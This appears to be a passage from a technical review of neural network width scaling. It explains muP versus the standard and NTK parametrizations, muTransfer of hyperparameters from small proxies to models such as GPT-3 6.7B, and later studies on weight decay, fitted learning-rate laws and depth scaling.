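The standard parametrization, the default in the software library PyTorch, starts hidden and output weights at size 1/√n and uses one learning rate throughout. As in the toy model of a weighted sum of n inputs, the rate then has to shrink like 1/n. This makes r = ½, which puts the standard parametrization in the kernel regime along with the NTK. In Yang and Hu's tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the largest learning rate at which their networks could train fell like 1/n under the standard parametrization and stayed constant under muP.

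muP asks for more than r = 0. Every layer's update has to affect the hidden values or the output by order one, and so do the initial output weights. The first condition on the output gives q = 1, and the second then gives p = 1. With min(p, q) = 1, the hidden layers need s = 0 and the input layer needs s = −1. No other stable abc-parametrization meets all of these conditions, apart from equivalent ways of writing the same one.

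| (input, hidden, output) | Standard, stable rate | NTK | muP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier exponents a | 0, 0, 0 | 0, ½, ½ | −½, 0, ½ |
| Initial-size exponents b | 0, ½, ½ | 0, 0, 0 | ½, ½, ½ |
| Learning-rate exponent c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Resulting initial weights | 1, 1/√n, 1/√n | 1, 1/√n, 1/√n | 1, 1/√n, 1/n |
| Resulting learning rates | 1/n, 1/n, 1/n | 1, 1/n, 1/n | n, 1, 1/n |
| r | ½ | ½ | 0 |

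At width 10,000, a weight between two hidden layers under muP starts at about 0.01, and a training step changes it by about 0.0001. The change affects a neuron's summed input as much as the starting value does, because the contributions of the initial weights mostly cancel while those of the updates reinforce each other. For networks with one hidden layer, muP is equivalent to the mean-field limit that several groups had already studied in 2018. It is mainly new for deeper networks with ordinary Gaussian initialization.

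### Testing the two limits

For most nonlinear networks, the computation needed to find a feature-learning limit exactly grows exponentially or faster with the number of training steps. Yang and Hu therefore ran their larger experiments on linear networks with one hidden layer, whose muP limit behaves exactly like a particular finite network with a nonrandom initialization.

The first experiment used Word2Vec, a method from 2013 that learns a list of numbers for each word by predicting words from their neighbors. The test was to complete analogies, such as "woman" is to "man" as "queen" is to which word. The training texts were text8, the first 100 million characters of a 2006 copy of Wikipedia, and fil9, a larger extract. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

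| Training text | Width 256 | Width 1,024 | muP limit | NNGP and NTK limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text8 | 41.58 | 42.56 | 43.31 | 0.0 |
| fil9 | 54.24 | 55.69 | 56.45 | 0.0 |

The zeros were to be expected, because word representations stay random in the kernel regime, so the model's answers are random picks from a vocabulary of more than 71,000 words. The other columns are more informative. They show that as networks under muP get wider, their accuracy rises towards that of the limit computed from the theory.

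The second experiment used Omniglot, which has 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. After training on many similar tasks, the network saw one example of each of five characters and had to classify new drawings of them. Guessing would give 20 per cent accuracy. The kernel limits of the linear network reached 41.68 per cent, and a finite network with only eight hidden neurons reached 64.54 per cent. The muP limit of the linear network did better than all the finite networks and also beat the kernel limits of a nonlinear network, so learning features helped more here than having a nonlinearity. This test was fairer to the kernel than the first, because the kernel's last layer could carry over what it had learned from the training tasks.

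Both tasks depend heavily on learned features, but linear networks are very different from modern ones. *Tensor Programs* methods later made it possible to compare deep nonlinear networks. *Efficient Computation of Deep Nonlinear Infinite-Width Neural Networks that Learn Features* introduces the π-limit, which changes training slightly by projecting the gradients and is much easier to compute. On both CIFAR-10 and Omniglot, these infinite networks outperformed finite networks trained normally. Infinite networks in the NTK limit had performed worse than finite ones, so this result is good evidence that they did worse because they lacked feature learning. It is weaker evidence about the exact limit of ordinary training, because the infinite and finite networks were trained differently.

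### Nguyen's ten images

Nguyen had worked on the kernel side of this divide. In *Dataset Distillation with Infinitely Wide Convolutional Networks* (2021), he, Novak and colleagues tried to compress the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into a handful of synthetic ones. They fitted a kernel regression to a few real images, using the NTK of an infinitely wide convolutional network, then adjusted the pixels of those images by gradient descent to reduce the regression's error on the real training data. Nguyen's previous paper had introduced the method and reached 40.5 per cent accuracy with ten images and the kernel of a fully connected network.

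With the convolutional kernel, ten synthetic images, one per class, gave 64.7 per cent accuracy on the test set. The best result for a finite network trained on ten images was 49.9 per cent, against 28.8 for the best earlier method based on finite networks. The gap between 64.7 and 49.9 overstates the accuracy lost by moving from the infinite limit to a finite network, because the two results come from different image sets, and the 64.7 per cent set had optimized labels as well as images. On the set that gave 49.9 per cent, the kernel scored about 59.1, so the loss on the same images was about 9.2 percentage points.

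With 500 images, accuracy was 4.5 points lower in the finite network than with the kernel. In experiments with that many images, the gap shrank as the finite network got wider, as the theory predicts. The kernel can therefore be a good guide to what a real network of moderate width will learn from a small dataset. It was a much worse guide on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. With one image per class, accuracy fell from about 34 per cent with the kernel to 15.7 per cent in the finite network.

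The method also gets around the kernel's main weakness, which is that it can't adapt its features to the data. Nguyen and colleagues changed the data to suit the kernel instead, which took thousands of hours of GPU time. Kernel regression is also useful on small datasets, where it can do better than neural networks, according to earlier studies that Yang cites.

### Do ordinary wide networks learn features?

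Yang and Hu's result about the standard parametrization seems to imply that ordinary networks should stop learning features as they get wider, but this depends on how they define stability. At a learning rate of 1/√n, the hidden values of a standard network do change by order one, and Yang and Hu classify the network as unstable because its outputs grow like √n.

*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) shows that this kind of instability is often harmless. Classifiers and language models usually train with cross-entropy loss, whose derivative with respect to each output is a predicted probability minus a target. This derivative can't exceed 1 in size, so very large outputs don't cause very large gradients. Training therefore remains stable at learning rates large enough for feature learning, which gives the standard parametrization a practical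 feature-learning limit of its own. In experiments, the theory predicted fairly accurately how the largest stable learning rate changes with width. The best learning rate often followed it, especially in transformers, the attention-based networks behind language models.

The dichotomy theorem still holds, since it covers only networks whose outputs stay bounded. But a very wide network with standard settings probably isn't in the kernel regime if it's trained with cross-entropy loss and a well-tuned learning rate.

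## Can settings tuned on a small model be used on a large one?

Under muP, a training step has about the same effect on every layer whatever the network's width, so a learning rate that suits a narrow network should also suit a wide one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) turns this idea into the three steps of muTransfer:

1. Put the large model, the target, in muP.
2. Build a small version of it, the proxy, usually by reducing only the width, and tune the proxy by ordinary trial and error.
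3. Copy the best settings to the target and train it once.

The compute needed for tuning then depends on the size of the proxy model, however large the target model is. Settings tuned on one proxy can also be used for a whole family of models.

### The rule for Adam

The learning rates in Section 3's table are for plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so a step moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η, even if its gradient is tiny. In a hidden neuron, the effects of these changes mostly add up over its n inputs, so η has to be proportional to 1/n.

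The input weights of a language model are its embeddings, a list of n numbers for each word. The model looks up one list at a time instead of adding up n terms, so the rate can stay where it is. Going from width 256 to width 4,096, a factor of 16, changes the settings as follows:

| Weights | Initial size | Adam learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hidden matrices | divided by 4 | divided by 16 |
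| Output weights | divided by 16 | divided by 16 |

If a learning rate of 0.004 works best on the proxy, the target's hidden matrices get 0.00025 and its embeddings keep 0.004. Only one learning rate has to be tuned, and the others follow from the rule. A transformer's attention scores also need 1/n scaling instead of the usual 1/√n, because the vectors that attention compares become correlated during training, so the terms in their dot products add up instead of mostly cancelling.

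### Why the best rate drifts under standard scaling

With standard settings, all weights share one learning rate. At width 4,096, a rate of 0.004 would change the hidden sums 16 times as much as it did at width 256. Dividing the shared rate by 16 fixes that, but then the embeddings learn 16 times more slowly. The best shared rate is a compromise that changes with width and gets worse as the network grows.

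Yang's team measured how the best learning rate changed with width in a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10. Under standard scaling, it shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192, and the narrow network's best rate gave very bad results on the widest one. Under muP, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at 8,192. A transformer of width 8,192 also did worse under standard scaling than under muP, even when the team tuned the standard learning rate at full size.

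### The first large tests

The most controlled test in *Tensor Programs V* used a translation model with 40 million parameters. The same amount of computing was enough to try either five settings on the full model or 64 on a proxy a quarter as wide. Over 25 repetitions of the whole search, the median score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, was 35.33 with muTransfer and 35.00 with direct tuning. The bigger difference was in reliability. At the 25th percentile of searches, the score was 35.27 with muTransfer and 33.62 with direct tuning. Copying the proxy's settings without muP made training diverge.

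The team tuned BERT-large, a 2018 language model with 350 million parameters, by trying 256 combinations of settings on a proxy model with 13 million parameters. The search took about as much compute as pretraining BERT-large once. The resulting model had a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published version. The team used the same search to choose settings for the smaller BERT-base.

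The best-known result is for the version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The proxy had 40 million parameters and a width of 256 instead of 4,096, and the search used 7 per cent of the computing needed for one pretraining run. The tuned model scored 72.0 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of picking the sensible continuation of a passage, without seeing any examples first. The original scored 67.4 per cent, and a GPT-3 model twice as large scored 70.9. The tuned model did worse than the original on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, scoring 74.7 per cent against 79.1 when the prompt included examples.

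Yang later described the tuned model as comparable to the one twice its size "with some asterisks". The tuned model used relative attention, which encodes the distance between words. The team retrained the original model for comparison, but discovered too late that this copy used absolute positions. The tuned model also kept diverging at 16-bit numerical precision, so the team trained it at 32-bit, while both versions of the original used 16-bit. Either difference may account for part of the improvement. The experiment still shows that settings from a model 168 times smaller can work well at 6.7 billion parameters.

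### Which settings carry over

According to *Tensor Programs V*, the settings that control optimization transfer from a small model to a large one. These are the learning rate and its schedule, momentum and Adam's similar constants, the initial size of the weights, and fixed multipliers on layers. Settings that mainly prevent overfitting, such as dropout (randomly switching off neurons) and weight decay (steadily shrinking the weights), don't transfer, because the right amount depends on both the model's size and how much data there is.

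The theory covers only transfer across width, but in experiments on transformers, Yang's team found that settings generally transferred across depth, batch size, text length and training time too. For this to work, the small model needed a width of at least roughly 256, about four layers and about 5,000 training steps. Even then, the best initial weight size did not transfer well across depth, and depth transfer failed altogether in transformers that normalize after each block instead of before it.

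Other settings may need their own width rules. In *σTransfer*, Bergna, Ruiz Mazo and colleagues (2026) studied the prior precision, a number that controls how uncertain a certain kind of Bayesian model is about its predictions. Its best value changed with width even under muP, so they derived a separate rescaling that made it stable.

### The Optimal Scaling Thesis and its users

Yang presents muTransfer as one instance of the Optimal Scaling Thesis, his general claim about infinite-size limits. For width, his argument starts with choosing a constant c to multiply a sum of n random numbers so that the result has a typical size of 1. The best c is 0.1 for 100 terms and 0.01 for 10,000, so it doesn't transfer. If we write c = α/√n, the best α is 1 in both cases. By the central limit theorem, the problem written in terms of α approaches a limit as n grows, and problems close to the same limit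 have nearly the same solution.

A parametrization's best settings don't necessarily transfer across width just because it has an infinite-width limit. The standard parametrization with a learning rate of 1/n has a limit in the kernel regime, but a wide network can perform better with settings that move away from that limit, so the best settings keep changing as width grows. *Tensor Programs V* argues on these grounds that muP should be the only parametrization whose settings transfer across width.

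Yang's own example in 2023 was xAI's Grok, but other developers have also taken an interest in muP. *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists models whose published recipes use variants of muP, including Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Cohere's Command A and Falcon-H1. Its evidence for closed or partly closed models is more circumstantial: Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, configuration files suggest muP in Grok-2, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites a muP paper that OpenAI staff co-wrote.

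However, "using" a small model's settings on a large one can mean something quite loose. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* that Falcon-H1's developers jointly tuned 35 multipliers, mainly to keep training stable and improve performance. They add that Nvidia tuned its similarly designed Nemotron-H separately at each size.

### Does a common limit guarantee useful transfer?

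Even if the best settings converge as networks get wider, they could do so too slowly to help. The proxy has to be wide enough that its best settings have nearly converged, yet narrow enough that a larger model still performs much better. *Tensor Programs V* states that it does not explain why such widths exist.

*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) compares two methods: tuning a small proxy model and then training a large one, or tuning at a single width. Let b be the distance between the proxy's best setting and that of an infinitely wide model. The loss curve is roughly a parabola near its minimum, so using the proxy's setting raises the loss by about b². Let a be the difference in loss between the proxy and the infinitely wide model when each has its own best settings. The paper proves that, for large computing budgets, the first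 method does better exactly when b² shrinks faster than a as the proxy gets wider.

Suppose quadrupling the width cuts a to a quarter. Transfer has a lasting advantage if b also falls to a quarter, since b² then falls to a sixteenth, but not if b only halves, since b² then falls to a quarter, just as a does. Under their assumptions, a common limit guarantees only that b halves. They also give an example where transfer fails under muP, in which a network with one hidden layer learns a function that depends on only a few directions in its input. The best learning rate for widths up to 8,192 was clearly wrong for wider networks, because the optimum suddenly jumped.

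Ghosh and colleagues conjecture that transfer usually works because the best learning rate depends mainly on a few directions in each weight update, the ones that reduce the loss most. In Llama-style language models, these directions accounted for most of the improvement, and their contribution was nearly identical at every width. The remaining directions helped more in wider models, but probably had little influence on the best learning rate. The pattern was weaker with Muon, a newer optimizer that spreads the improvement over many directions.

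Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, proved that the best learning rate does converge in linear networks. With one training example, target y and L trained layers, the output of a very wide network after one step of gradient descent is approximately

f = ηLKy

where K is the average squared input. The output hits the target when η = 1/(LK), so with K = 1 and ten layers the best learning rate is 0.1 at any large width. Under standard scaling with one fixed learning rate, the best value tends to zero instead.

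After more steps, the output is a complicated polynomial in η. Hayou used the Master Theorem to show that its coefficients converge as width grows, and that the best learning rate also converges if the limiting loss has a single minimum. After one step, the gap between the best learning rate and its limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, but the proof gives no rate for later steps, so it doesn't show how wide a proxy should be. It also covers only linear networks trained with plain gradient descent, with the first and last layers frozen for simplicity. In Hayou's experiments, transfer also held in small nonlinear networks trained with Adam.

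### Is weight decay doing the work?

*Tensor Programs V* had set weight decay aside as a setting that doesn't transfer, but it turned out to matter a great deal for the transfer of learning rates. In PyTorch's AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, each step shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting. When muP divides η by 16 for a model 16 times wider, the decay also becomes 16 times weaker. "Independent" weight decay prevents this by multiplying λ by 16.

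Kosson and colleagues compared the two kinds of weight decay by pretraining LLaMA-style models of different widths, with up to about a billion parameters, on 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Learning rates transferred well with independent decay and poorly with standard decay. Late in training, the growth and decay of the weights balance, and each step changes a weight matrix by a fraction proportional to √(ηλ). Standard decay makes this fraction four times smaller in a model 16 times wider, as muP prescribes. But independent decay, which works better, keeps the fraction the same at both widths.

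muP's learning rates assume that updates line up with a layer's inputs far better than the weights do, by a factor that grows like the square root of the layer's width. Kosson and colleagues found that this holds only briefly at the start of training, after which the ratio falls to about 1 at every width. Their batches contained about a million tokens, while their layers had at most about 6,000 inputs. With so many tokens in a batch, most of an update's effect on the output for one token comes from the other tokens, and those effects line up poorly. The infinite-width theorems describe the opposite case, in which the width is far larger than the batch. They remain true, but a typical language model is outside that regime for most of its training.

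On this account, muP helps long runs mainly by making early updates smaller in wide models, much as a learning-rate warmup does. Kosson and colleagues tested this by replacing muP's scaling with an explicit warmup that started at 1/16 of the usual rate and rose exponentially. Learning rates again transferred well, although the schedule could need tuning and was less stable at high rates. A long linear warmup didn't work as well. Kosson and colleagues still consider muP with independent weight decay a good recipe, and their evidence supports using it even if the original explanation is incomplete.

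Seo and colleagues trained models that mix transformer blocks with state-space blocks, which carry a running summary of the text. Removing weight decay changed the loss by at most 0.4 per cent, but their runs lasted only 2,000 steps, too few for weight decay to have its full effect, so this doesn't contradict the longer experiments. Their main result was that plain muP kept the best learning rate the same from width 256 to 2,048. This is hard to credit to the theory, because state-space blocks fall outside its conditions and a more elaborate version of muP, with rules derived for those blocks, did worse.

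### Competition from a fitted formula

A developer can also skip the theory, measure the best learning rate at several small sizes and extrapolate. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared this approach with muTransfer on mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. From models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters, they fitted

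best learning rate ∝ N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the model cuts the best rate by about 14 per cent, and doubling the data cuts it by about 22 per cent. For muTransfer, they tuned a proxy with 2 billion parameters and added recent corrections for depth, weight decay and training length.

They then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, and the fitted formula gave better results than muTransfer at both sizes. After a final training phase on higher-quality data, the smaller model scored 43.51 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with the fitted formula and 42.23 per cent with muTransfer. On CMMLU, a Chinese counterpart, the scores were 42.81 and 40.58 per cent.

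Zhou and colleagues argue that modern architectures have removed much of the problem muP was meant to solve. Tuning separate learning rates for the embeddings, hidden layers and output brought almost no improvement over one shared rate. Attention scores didn't blow up with width either, because the models normalize the vectors that attention compares. When they left this normalization out of the calculation, the blow-up described in *Tensor Programs V* reappeared.

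This is the most serious practical challenge to muTransfer so far, though it covers only one training schedule and one type of architecture. It also tests muP together with several later additions, any of which could be responsible for the weaker result. The fitted formula has a drawback too, since it needs searches at several model sizes instead of one.

### Making the model deeper

Large models are usually deeper as well as wider, and the width theory assumes a fixed depth. In a transformer, each block adds its output to a running total. With L blocks, random contributions add up to about √L times the size of one, while the changes made by training tend to point in the same direction and add up to about L times the size of one. In 2023, Yang and colleagues proposed Depth-muP, which multiplies each block's output by 1/√L. CompleteP, which Nolan Dey and colleagues introduced in 2025, multiplies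 it by 1/L instead.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*, explain the difference by counting the matrices inside a block. If a block multiplies by W₁ and then W₂, a training step changes their product through the change in W₁ alone, the change in W₂ alone, and the two changes combined. With L = 100 blocks and a multiplier of 1/√L = 0.1, each matrix can change by only about a tenth of its size per step if the total change is to stay at order 1. The combined term then contributes 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 per block, or 0.1 in total, and this total shrinks toward zero as depth grows. With a multiplier of 1/L = 0.01, each matrix can change by an amount comparable to its own size, and the combined terms add up to order 1.

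Depth-muP can be adequate for blocks with a single matrix, because they have no joint change, but transformer blocks have several matrices. In experiments on GPT-2-style models, Zheng and colleagues found that learning rates transferred reliably across width and depth with the 1/L rule, but often did not with Depth-muP or standard scaling.

Results differ on how depth affects the best learning rate. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks*, derive a rule in which the learning rate falls as depth to the power −3/2, so a network eight times deeper needs a rate about 23 times lower. Seo and colleagues saw no shift between 4 and 32 layers, even though neighboring rates in their tests were only about a factor of three apart. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent at the start of training, whereas Seo and colleagues used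 AdamW, which may explain the discrepancy.

Using only the width rule on a deeper model can reduce its accuracy. Hou, Graham and Yurtsever (2026), in *Weight Scale Rebalancing*, tuned a 12-layer image transformer of width 128 and applied its settings under muP to four larger models. The table gives their accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Model | muP, settings from the proxy | Tuned directly |
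|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 79.22% | 79.82% |
| ViT-B | 79.84% | 80.12% |
| Swin-T | 79.39% | 80.41% |
| Swin-B | 79.90% | 82.49% |

The first three models are about as deep as the proxy and lost at most about one point. Swin-B, which has 18 blocks in its third stage alone, lost 2.6 points. It fitted even its training data poorly, which suggests that the steps were too large for the deep stage. This was a demanding test of muP, because Hou and colleagues tuned the proxy on the much smaller CIFAR images and ran each large model only once. But the other three models had the same change of data and did much better, so depth is the most likely cause of Swin-B's larger drop. The GPT-3 experiment avoided this problem by shrinking only the width and keeping all 32 blocks in the proxy.
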